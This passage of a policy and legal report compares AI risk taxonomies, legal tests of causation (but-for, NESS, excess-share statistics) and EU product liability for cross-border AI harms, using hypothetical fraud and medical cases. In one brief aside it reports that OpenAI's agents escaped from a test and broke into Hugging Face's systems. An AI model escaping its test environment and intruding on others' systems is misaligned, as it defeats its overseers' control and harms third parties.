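The four risks named in the Code closely match four of the eight listed by Bengio and colleagues. The other four are criminal content, unreliability, and risks to jobs and autonomy. The invoice fraud falls within this second group, which the Code does not name.

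*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, instead sorts harms to society by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. This produces six types. Responsibility may be spread over so many creators that no one in particular is accountable. An AI system may have a much bigger impact than its creators expected, or a worse one. Its creators may knowingly allow harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. The last two types are the use of AI as a weapon by criminals and by states.

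Under this scheme the fraud's label depends on which participant the analyst examines. The gang's part is criminal weaponisation. The American company's part could be an unexpectedly harmful result or, if the company foresaw such frauds and published the weights anyway, wilful indifference. The scheme's main advantage is that it makes the analyst consider everyone in the chain. But the labels also depend on what participants knew and intended, which outsiders often can't find out. Critch and Russell also designed the scheme for societal-scale harm, so a single gang's fraud may be too small for it.

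### The fraud under each scheme

| Scheme | What it records | Label for the fraud | What the label omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | Societal outcome; contributing sources | Economy or information, if large enough | The gang's intent and the publisher's decision |
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | Entity, intent, stage | Human, intentional, post-deployment | The publisher and whoever removed the safeguards |
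| Slattery and colleagues, domains | Type of hazard or harm | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Whether the model was open, and who altered it |
| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse, malfunction or systemic effect | Malicious use: criminal activity | The publisher and whoever removed the safeguards |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Risks specific to the most advanced models | Probably none of the four | The fraud itself, unless the provider identifies it separately |
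| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable, and whether they acted deliberately | Criminal weaponisation, if large enough | What the victims lost |

The Code's category of harmful manipulation nearly covers this fraud, because the letters deceive people into paying. But the category concerns manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The accounts staff of 2,000 firms are not really a large population, and most of them don't make high-stakes decisions. The wider search for other risks would probably not identify the fraud either, because many models can write a business letter in Portuguese.

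### Borders, chains and latency

None of these schemes classifies risks by whether the harm crosses borders, how long the causal chain is, or how long the harm takes to appear, though some include related ideas. The EU definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, so it considers where the harm occurs but not whether it came from abroad. Uuk and colleagues' 50 sources of risk include "complex attribution and responsibility" and harm that is hard to recognise because it appears subtly or over a long time. Critch and Russell's category of diffuse responsibility depends on how many actors contributed, which is related to the length of the causal chain.

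The Code comes closest to covering timing and causation, which three of its six "contributing characteristics" concern. It lists these for providers to consider when assessing a risk: whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, can materialise faster than people can respond, can set off other risks, or is hard to reverse, and whether a few actors can cause disproportionate harm. However, the characteristic about speed covers only fast harms, and none of the six covers harms that stay hidden for years. Asbestos, for example, would score highly on irreversibility but not on speed. The characteristic about setting off other risks concerns what happens after a harm, whereas proving what caused the fraud means tracing the steps before it.

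In the taxonomies' defence, whether a harm crosses borders or is delayed depends more on the particular case than on its category. One invoice fraud may stay within São Paulo while another runs through four countries. Product categories have the same limitation. The label "faulty glucose sensor" does not indicate that most of the severe events Abbott had counted occurred outside the United States.

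The countries involved and the delay before anyone noticed the harm would then belong in records of individual incidents, but the best-known records may not include them either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its Incident Tracker as classifying reported incidents by risk domain, cause, type and severity of harm, people affected, alleged developer, time and effect on national security. That list includes neither fact. The initiative does record jurisdictions in a separate map of AI laws and policies, but for the rules rather than the harms.

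For the fraud, it would be enough to add the countries of the publisher, the person who altered the model, the gang and the victims; the separate decisions that led to the loss; and the dates of publication, first payment and discovery. The dates matter because latency depends on which event counts as the cause. It is 17 months if counted from publication, which is the figure a regulator needs when deciding how companies should publish weights. A bank improving its fraud checks needs the time from the letters, which is only three months.

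### How narrow the EU's list should be

The Code's list of named risks changed during drafting. The first draft had six categories, including discrimination at scale and the automated use of AI in research, according to Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024). The third draft moved fundamental rights to a secondary group of risks. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that developers cannot know all the uses of a general-purpose model, so the downstream firms that build it into products should be responsible for its effects on those rights.

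This argument has some merit. A developer can measure before release whether a model finds software vulnerabilities, but whether the model discriminates against anyone depends partly on whether a customer uses it to write poems or to rank job applicants. The Act's wording also supports a narrow list, because a systemic risk must be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older software can discriminate too.

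In March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the Act objected in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, 2025). They told the European Commission's vice-president that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention". In their view, the drafters had confused the test for which models the rules cover with the test for which risks providers must assess. Capability or reach determines which models are covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses. Similarly, if a law requires inspections only for heavy lorries, the inspector still checks their brakes, although cars have brakes too.

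The signatories do not address the words "specific to", which are the main obstacle to their reading. The Act's recitals support that reading better, since their examples of systemic risk include harmful bias and discrimination. The final Code partly adopted the signatories' position by requiring providers to look for risks to fundamental rights, but it kept the condition that risks be linked to advanced capabilities.

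Hacker and colleagues think the problem lies in the Act as well as the Code. They argue that large-scale discrimination and systematic false statements could destabilise institutions and still fall outside the definition. A threshold based on computing power could also miss a small model built deeply into critical infrastructure. They would drop the requirement of an impact on the EU market and rely on harm to health, safety, rights or society. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which lists risk categories that very large online platforms must assess, including effects on fundamental rights and elections.

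Hugging Face instead objected that the first draft's list was too speculative. It expected most systemic harm to come from companies deploying immature AI on a huge scale, for example when faulty AI-written code causes an outage like CrowdStrike's. It proposed grouping risks by mechanism, such as unsuitable use in critical settings or abuse that AI makes much easier to scale up. The fraud would fit the second group. But Hugging Face also dismissed loss of control as speculative and poorly defined. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

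Hugging Face was more persuasive on manipulation, which it thought depended too much on context for developers to evaluate in the model alone. The drafters used much the same reasoning to move fundamental rights off the core list, yet they kept manipulation on it. That reasoning is also weak when the flaw is in the model itself. If a model rates identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's name, every recruitment service built on it may inherit the bias, and only the developer can correct it in the model. It therefore seems reasonable to use capability to decide which companies have extra duties, but capability seems a poor guide to the harms they must look for.

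The standard for capability also changes as models improve. Hacker and colleagues warn that a definition tied to the current frontier may be outdated before regulators can enforce it. The model in the fraud may have been among the most advanced when the company published it. Newer models had probably overtaken it by the time the gang used it, but its letters were just as convincing.

### Whether long lists can guide priorities

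Slattery and colleagues list 1,725 risks, but accept that their repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. The list is therefore little help to a regulator with 20 inspectors who has to choose which risks to address first. Counting how often a risk appears is a poor substitute, because it measures what writers have paid attention to. Risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in only 7% of the frameworks, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%, but either could still be important.

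The case for long lists is that people can't rank a risk they have overlooked. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, so a company relying on an average one would miss the other 16. They suggest using the full set as a checklist in design reviews. A shared list also helps people notice when they use one word for different problems. "Privacy," for example, can mean a model leaking its training data or government surveillance.

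The MIT group has since tried to add the missing ranking in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that asked 272 experts to assess the 24 subdomains in three rounds. The experts estimated how severe each risk could become by 2030, first if governments and companies added no new safeguards and then if they took practical, cost-effective measures. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

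They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards are introduced. The categories overlap, since a cyberattack made possible by a dangerous capability could count under both, so the estimates cannot be combined as if the risks were independent. Doing so would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The ranking also does little to show which risks to prioritize, because three-quarters of them are above a level most regulators would find intolerable.

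The comparison between the two scenarios is more useful. With practical measures, only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. A regulator could start with affordable measures for the risks that fell below 10% and look for structural remedies for the other five. The MIT group also concluded that some risks, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, may need international coordination because one country's rules cannot contain them. However, the experts rated vulnerability by industry and role (such as developer or user), not by country.

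The survey's five-year period also affects which risks rank highly. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, the researchers chose five years because it was near enough for grounded judgements and far enough to include emerging risks. That period suits cyberattacks, but it lowers the ranking of harms that appear long after their cause. If experts in 1930 had ranked the dangers of asbestos over the next five years, they would have left out nearly all the mesothelioma that new exposure would later cause.

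## How to establish that an AI system caused a harm

A regulator can rank a risk without showing that it has hurt anyone, but a patient who sues a chatbot's developer has to show that the chatbot caused that patient's illness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in English-speaking legal systems divide this into two issues. The factual issue is whether the conduct contributed to the harm at all. The other, called proximate or legal cause, is how far responsibility should extend, for example when a criminal freely chooses to misuse a model. The factual issue comes first, because courts almost never hold a defendant liable for a harm the defendant clearly did not help to cause.

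### The but-for test

Under the usual test of factual causation, a defendant's conduct is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a hospital's AI tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary, a doctor who relies on the summary prescribes penicillin, and the patient has an allergic reaction. The reaction would not have happened without the omission, so the omission was a cause.

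The test requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who destroys a tugboat's life preserver before a crewman falls overboard and drowns. Nobody can be sure that another sailor would have thrown the preserver in time, or far enough. The same doubt arises when a hospital skips a human check of its AI summaries and a mistake gets through, because a tired reviewer might have missed it.

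It is also unclear what a court should imagine in place of the developer's conduct. Without this tool, the hospital might have kept its handwritten notes, or it might have bought a competitor's product that made the same mistake. The second possibility is realistic because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, narrow the comparison by requiring a causal link between the injury and the wrongful aspect of the conduct. If the developer's fault was skipping a test for missing allergies, the court should imagine the same tool after that test, not a hospital without AI.

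### When a harm has more causes than it needs

The but-for test fails when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose an insurer refuses a claim whenever either of two AI tools finds an undisclosed illness in the medical file. The tools use models from different companies, and both misread "no history of heart disease" as a history of heart disease. The insurer refuses to pay for an operation, and the patient's condition worsens. Without either one of the errors, the other would still have triggered the refusal, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test.

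The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers usually illustrate the problem with this test using two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. The test implies that neither fire was a cause, and courts reject that conclusion. Many legal texts still officially endorse the test, although *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) calls it "painfully inadequate" as a general definition.

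The best-known alternative asks whether the event was a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states it formally. An event A₁ is a cause of B if there is a set of events that actually occurred,

S = {A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ},

such that S is sufficient for B, but S without A₁ is not.

In the insurance case, let S contain the first tool's error, the patient's claim and the insurer's rule that one finding is enough. Together they are sufficient for a refusal, but without the error they are not, so the first error was a cause. A second set, with the other tool's error in its place, gives the same result for that tool. The two tests also differ on other versions of the case:

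| How the insurer uses the tools | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, which misreads the file | That tool's error | That tool's error |
| Two tools; either can trigger a refusal; both misread the file | Neither error | Both errors |
| The second tool sees only files that the first has passed, but would have made the same error | Neither | The first tool's error only |
| Five tools; three findings trigger a refusal; all five misread the file | None of the errors | All five errors |

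Some lawyers try to save the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail, for example as a refusal by two tools rather than a refusal. Wright and Puppe object that this could make anything a cause. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, then wearing the hat becomes necessary for the injury as described.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* points out that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". Wright and Puppe reply that every step of the causal process must have taken place. If someone swallows a deadly poison but an attacker kills them with an axe before it takes effect, the poison did not cause their death, even though it was enough to kill them. To apply the test to the insurer's tools, someone would need detailed records showing that each tool read the file, made its finding and passed it on.

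Courts also don't apply NESS reasoning to every case. Suppose the developer never warned insurers about the flaw, and this insurer's staff never read warnings anyway. Either failure was enough to let the error through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts usually impose no liability for duplicate failures to act like these, although they do for duplicate actions. This matters for AI because many complaints are about a missing warning, test or safeguard.

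### Many small contributions

Gomez and colleagues found that the but-for question cannot be answered for single interactions in two of the incidents they examined. One was psychological harm from conversations with AI. The other was the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes, or fabricated images of real people. At the peak, users made about 6,700 of these images an hour. A woman who appeared in hundreds of them would probably be just as distressed if any one image had not been made.

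Courts faced a similar problem before AI. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man who possessed images of a child's sexual abuse, as did many others. The victim suffered from knowing that the images were so widespread, and no single possessor was necessary or sufficient for that suffering. Wright and Puppe read the ruling as treating each possessor as a cause, which is also the result the NESS test gives.

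This reasoning fits the deepfakes fairly well, because each image clearly adds to a known harm. It is harder to apply to a psychotic episode that follows 3,000 conversations with a chatbot. Nobody knows how many conversations, or what kind, would be sufficient to cause the episode, or whether the person would have become ill without any. In such cases, the evidence has to come from comparing large groups of people.

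### Three hundred extra cases

Suppose 10 million people start using a chatbot, and the yearly number of cases of some illness among them rises from 1,000 to 1,300. If nothing else changed, about 300 cases are excess, meaning more than would have occurred without the chatbot. Their share of the total is

(O − E) / O = (1,300 − 1,000) / 1,300 ≈ 23%,

where O is the observed number and E the expected number. If 23% is all that anyone knows about a particular patient, that patient cannot show that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause. Nor can any of the others. The share exceeds half only when the number of cases more than doubles.

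This produces a strange threshold at 2,000 cases a year. At 1,900, the chatbot would account for 900 cases, less than half, so no patient could win. But at 2,100, every patient could win, including the 1,000 who would have become ill anyway. Some courts soften this result by presuming causation or by making liability proportional to the probability of causation.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 300 extra cases. If cases occur independently at a steady rate, a yearly count that averages 1,000 normally varies by about 32 in either direction. But a recession, a new diagnostic rule or a different mix of users could also raise the count, so researchers need to compare users with a similar group who did not use the chatbot.

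Detecting the effect also requires a large population. In a country with 100,000 users and the same rates, doctors would expect 10 cases and see 13. A count of 13 or more would occur by chance in about one year in five, so the country's health authority would have no reason to suspect a problem. A hundred such countries could find the effect by pooling their figures. The provider could look for it alone if it recorded diagnoses, but it usually sees only conversations.

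Even a perfectly measured 23% need not be the probability that the chatbot caused one person's illness. The excess may be concentrated in a small group:

| | Users | Expected cases | Observed cases | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1 million | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 9 million | 900 | 900 | 0% |
| All users | 10 million | 1,000 | 1,300 | 23% |

A heavy user in this example has a strong statistical case, while the others have none. Even the heavy user's statistics may not be enough for a court. Wright and Puppe argue that courts should, and usually do, require a belief about what happened in the particular case, rather than a probability alone. So the heavy user would also want to show the court the actual conversations.

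The excess is also a net figure. If the chatbot made 500 people ill and kept 200 others well, the count would still rise by 300, but the chatbot would have caused 500 of the 1,300 cases, or 38%. The chatbot could also have brought an illness forward by a few months within the same year, which would not change the yearly count. The 23% is therefore the lowest possible average for the group, if the comparison is sound.

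This difficulty comes from how common the illness is, not from the technology. If ten cases were expected instead of 1,000, the 300 extra cases would be 97% of the total, and almost every patient could win. Mesothelioma among asbestos workers is close to this situation. A medicine that slightly raises the risk of heart attacks presents much the same difficulty as the chatbot, although it is an ordinary product with one manufacturer.

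### Japan's data breaches

Japanese companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission counted 166 reports of leaks through unauthorised access in April 2026, 163 in May and 185 in June, according to its summary of recent trends, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*. The number rose to 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, and to 830 in the first 16 days of October.

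At the spring rate, there would have been about 90 reports in those 16 days. The excess is about 740, or 89% of the total, which is far too large to be chance. That excess needs an explanation, but the commission's figures contain no information about AI, so they can't show how much of it, if any, AI caused.

Several reports can also come from the same incident. When a company stores its customers' data with a contractor, both may report the same leak, and an attack on one supplier can affect many clients. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a single attack in November, on the service KARTE, affected about 2,200 companies. That number exceeds the 2,094 reports the commission received between April and mid-October. But double counting probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If one attack had produced 400 of October's 830 reports, the remaining 430 would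 still be nearly five times the spring rate.

Security specialists disagree about the cause. Yoshikawa (2026), in *不正アクセスなぜ急増 原因はAIか、それとも…… 専門家の見解は*, interviewed the technology chief of the Japanese security firm LAC, who thought that many companies had simply finished their investigations and announced their breaches at the same time, in late September. The executive also knew of no public information showing that the attackers had used AI agents or open models such as GLM-5.3. The timing of announcements explains the commission's count less well, because companies must report breaches to the commission soon after discovering them, regardless of when they tell the public. But news of other breaches may have led companies to check their own systems and discover older breaches.

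In ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か 識者「使われていない方が不自然」* (2026), an analyst at the internet security company Akamai accepted that outsiders cannot determine whether a particular cyberattack involved AI, but found it unnatural to assume that none did. Many of the attacks seemed to combine several minor weaknesses instead of exploiting one serious one, and AI is very good at this. It can also write attack code in minutes, while people need days or weeks.

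This is reasonable evidence that AI played some part, but it gives no basis for a percentage. Skilled people can also combine minor weaknesses, and a tool's suitability for a job does not prove that anyone used it. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, and the public evidence supports little more than that. To estimate AI's share, investigators could examine the records of a random sample of breaches. For each attack that involved AI, they would also have to decide whether the attackers would have succeeded without it.

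### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists seven large organisations in the United States that had serious computer failures between 11 and 17 November 2026: Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The aviation failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Many people suspected a common cause, but the government and the companies maintained that there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Microsoft also ruled out AI and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer.

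Nobody can calculate an excess here without knowing how many such failures occur in a normal week. But an official did describe a causal chain for one of the seven. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and an alert in October urged organisations to install the fixes quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, did not restart properly after this patching.

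If Clayton is right, the AI passes the but-for test for the NSA's outage, unless a person would have found the same flaws by then. Passing the test makes the AI a factual cause, but it is still a poor candidate for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a railway that carelessly delays a train, which is then hit by a flood much further down the line. The damage would not have happened without the delay, yet few people would call the delay the cause. The NSA's outage was less of a coincidence, since urgent patching is known to break things. But finding the flaws was not wrongful, and leaving them unpatched might have been worse. Any fault probably lay in how the agency tested or installed the patches.

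### Logs, identifiers and reruns

Statistics and official statements are poor substitutes for a record of what a system did. Several kinds of technical evidence could shorten the inquiry, but different parties hold them, often in different countries.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who usually holds it | How open-weight models weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What a system received, produced and did, and when | The provider of a hosted model, the deployer, and the owner of any computer the system contacted | Only the person running the copy has the model's log, and can delete it |
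| Agent identifiers: labels that an agent presents to websites | Which agent acted, and for whom | The organisation that issues the labels, and the websites | The person running the agent can leave the label out |
| Content provenance: signed records or hidden marks in a file | Which tool made or altered an image, recording or text | Anyone with the file, though some marks need the provider's detector | Users can switch off the marking |
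| Model fingerprints: characteristic patterns in a model's answers or weights | Which model, or family of models, was involved | Researchers and developers who can test the model | Fine-tuning can blur the pattern, which never identifies the user anyway |

One log may not be enough to establish whose AI system caused a harm. In the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face's log showed what the intruders had done, but OpenAI had to reveal whose agents they were. An agent identifier would have shown this immediately, but an agent that breaks into a website has little reason to present one. Identifiers are more useful for agents that do damage while following the rules.

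In the invoice fraud, Brazilian police would have the letters and the payment records. If the gang had used a hosted American model, the provider might find the account that requested the letters, although the police would probably need help from the American authorities to get the account holder's name. But the gang ran an altered open-weight model on its own computers in a third country, so it controls the only record of its requests. A fingerprint might connect the letters to a family of models, but it would not show who removed the safeguards or typed the request.

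Logs also have to be kept until someone needs them. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a harm takes two years to recognise, the logs could already have been deleted. Keeping every conversation for decades would help future claimants, but it would also expose users' private lives to employees, hackers and governments.

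Investigators can run an AI system again, which they cannot do with most other causes of harm, such as a doctor's decision. They could give the insurer's tool the same medical file 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times with the misread sentence changed to "healthy heart". If the original sentence led to 900 refusals and the new one to 60, the wording would account for at least 840 of the 900, or 93%. The calculation is the same as for the 1,300 patients, but every run uses the same file, so differences between people cannot distort the result.

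To rerun the model, investigators need its exact version, its settings and the original input. A provider may have retired a hosted model long before the case reaches court. If the model's weights are open, anyone who keeps a copy can test it years later, although open weights also make it harder to identify the person responsible.

When several AI agents work together, investigators also have to decide which of them contributed to the result. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a method for this based on the NESS test. It treats an agent's failure to act as a possible cause only if the agent had a duty to act. The paper also includes an experiment on human judges' bias toward assigning more responsibility to whichever contributor looks most prominent. Such a method depends on the quality of the agents' logs, which may belong to several companies.

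### The comparison with climate damage

Climate scientists face a similar problem, since nobody can trace a heatwave to one power station and heatwaves occurred before industry existed. They run climate models many times, with and without human emissions, and compare how often a heatwave of a given severity occurs. If the chance in any year is 1% without emissions and 4% with them, the share of the risk due to emissions is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. This is the excess share again, calculated from probabilities instead of cases. In 2004 Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen used this approach to study Europe's 2003 heatwave and concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer.

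Scientists can also divide responsibility among emitters. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne has nearly the same effect wherever it comes from, and a company's share of emissions is a reasonable first estimate of its share of the warming. A Peruvian farmer relied on this reasoning to sue the German power company RWE, which had produced nearly half a percent of the world's industrial emissions. In 2025 a German court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage abroad, but dismissed the claim because the flood risk to the farmer's house was too low.

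The climate analogy fails at this step because a chatbot's answers, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, differ in how much harm they do. One conversation may do serious damage while a billion others do none, so a provider with 40% of the market may have caused far more or far less than 40% of the harm. Climate simulations are also a poor model for studying AI. Scientists can use physical laws and long temperature records to estimate what the climate would have been without emissions. Nobody has a comparably tested model of a society without chatbots, and providers change the chatbots every few months, while researchers are still measuring their effects.

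In one respect, AI investigators are better off than climate scientists, because a conversation with a hosted chatbot usually leaves a log with a time, an account and a model version. Climate scientists rely on probabilities because a molecule of carbon dioxide carries no record of the company that released it. For a hosted AI system, the evidence may exist but is often difficult to get because a company in another country holds it.

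## Who pays when the harm crosses a border

A victim who can prove what caused a harm may still go unpaid because the company is abroad or has no money, or because the law excludes the loss. In a hypothetical case set in 2028, Anna, who lives in Vienna and has epilepsy, gets a health app from her clinic. A ten-person company in Estonia built the app on a large American provider's model. The app draws up a schedule that reduces her medication much too quickly. She has a seizure on the stairs and breaks her hip, and her treatment and lost earnings come to €300,000.

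The parents of a Chinese national with epilepsy have made a similar allegation in a real lawsuit against OpenAI in California, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the medication that was keeping their daughter alive.

### Which court and whose law

Under EU rules, Anna can sue the Estonian company in Estonia, where it is based, or in Vienna, where she was hurt. She can also sue the clinic in Vienna. She has no contract with the American provider, and EU rules leave it to Austrian law whether she can sue that company at home. She can instead sue it in California, where it has its headquarters.

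A California judge could dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets American courts turn away claims that another country's courts are better placed to decide. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's.

OpenAI is using this kind of argument against victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its lawyers argue that any legal action belongs in British Columbia, as Proctor (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province sued in a California federal court in September. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected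 an internal recommendation to tell the police about the attacker's ChatGPT conversations, Law360 reports in *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

The choice of court can affect both the evidence available and the damages awarded, which helps explain why a Canadian province prefers a Californian court while a Californian company prefers a Canadian one. American procedure gives claimants broad access to a company's documents. Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and the cap is now around half a million Canadian dollars.

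The court that takes the case must then decide whose law applies. In a product liability claim, EU courts normally apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. For Anna, that means Austrian law. A company that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in that country can insist on the law of its own country, but a provider that sells its model throughout Europe would struggle to show that it could not foresee them. A Californian court would compare the interests of the governments involved, so it might apply Austrian law too.

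### Software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), five days before the deadline, that Austria had not introduced a government bill in parliament. Until Austria passes a law, Anna cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although Austrian judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. Suppose Austria has done so by 2028.

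Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Anna has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, explicitly including AI systems, whether it runs on her phone or on a distant server. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, considering its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release.

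The defendants might reply that the app only gave Anna information, which does not count as a product. They could cite a 2021 Austrian case in which a reader had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice decided, under the old directive, that the newspaper was not a defective product. But the app worked out a schedule for one patient, rather than giving every reader the same text. The new directive's recitals also provide that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Anna probably has the better argument, but European courts have not yet settled the question.

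### Which company answers

The Estonian company is the app's manufacturer, so it is liable for any defect, including one in the model it built into the app. The American provider is also liable if its model was a defective component. Anna can claim the full €300,000 from either, and the one that pays can try to recover some of it from the other. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a firm that substantially modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a manufacturer of the modified model.

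If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets Anna claim against the company that imported the product or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can claim against a firm that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch, but this is little help with software delivered from a server. If she can't identify any responsible company in the EU, a distributor, or in some circumstances an online marketplace, must name one within a month or become liable itself.

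The clinic only used the app, so Anna would have to show under ordinary Austrian law that it was careless, for example because no doctor checked the schedule. If the Estonian company had built the app on a free, open-source model released outside any commercial activity, the model's developer would not be liable to her under the directive, but the Estonian company would still be liable for the model's defects.

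### What Anna has to prove

Once Anna has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendants to disclose the relevant evidence they hold, while protecting trade secrets. She could ask for the app's logs, the exact model version and any tests on questions about medication. If a defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. Claimants elsewhere may find it harder to get such evidence. British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

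The court must also presume a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for instance by lacking a legally required logging function. Once Anna has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. A seizure is a typical result of withdrawing anti-seizure medication too fast.

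A broader presumption helps claimants who still face excessive difficulty proving their case after disclosure, for example because the technology is too complex. They need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. This helps victims of opaque models more than those with weak statistical evidence. A patient whose only evidence is a 23% chance that a chatbot caused their illness would probably still lose.

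The defendants can rebut all these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. AI companies may often try this defence, since their models behave in unexpected ways. But the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew, and a few hundred test questions about medication might have exposed this flaw. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

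Anna has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, though many cases of mesothelioma take longer than that. A substantial modification starts a new period, so an app whose underlying model changes may have a different deadline for each version.

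### Collecting the money

If Anna wins in Vienna, she can enforce the judgment in Estonia without first asking an Estonian court to approve it. But a ten-person company may not have €300,000 to pay her.

Enforcing an Austrian judgment against the American provider is harder because no treaty obliges American courts to accept it. California law generally lets courts enforce a foreign money judgment, but not if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant or its procedures were fundamentally unfair. The provider could therefore argue again that the Viennese court lacked jurisdiction over it. Anna can avoid going through American courts if the provider has bank accounts or other assets in the EU. An authorised representative in the EU is easier to reach but may have little money of its own.

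### The losses the directive leaves out

Product law is best suited to claims like Anna's, because she is a person with a physical injury. Claims for many of the harms described in earlier sections would fail even if the harms happened entirely inside the EU.

| Victim | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A user whose doctors diagnose a psychotic episode | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| A family whose photographs an AI agent deletes | Yes, unless they can restore them at no cost |
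| A job applicant whom a biased tool rejects | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| A firm that pays a fraudulent invoice | No, because only people can claim, and lost money alone does not count |
| A mayor whom a chatbot falsely links to bribery | No, because damage to reputation does not count |
| A company whose systems an AI agent breaks into | No, because only people can claim |

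These exclusions matter more as agents begin to handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes, even if the company was not at fault, but it is not liable for purely financial losses.

Victims of excluded harms can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law to help them, the AI Liability Directive, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the victim had sued. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts would also have presumed that the breach influenced the AI's output, as long as that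 was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

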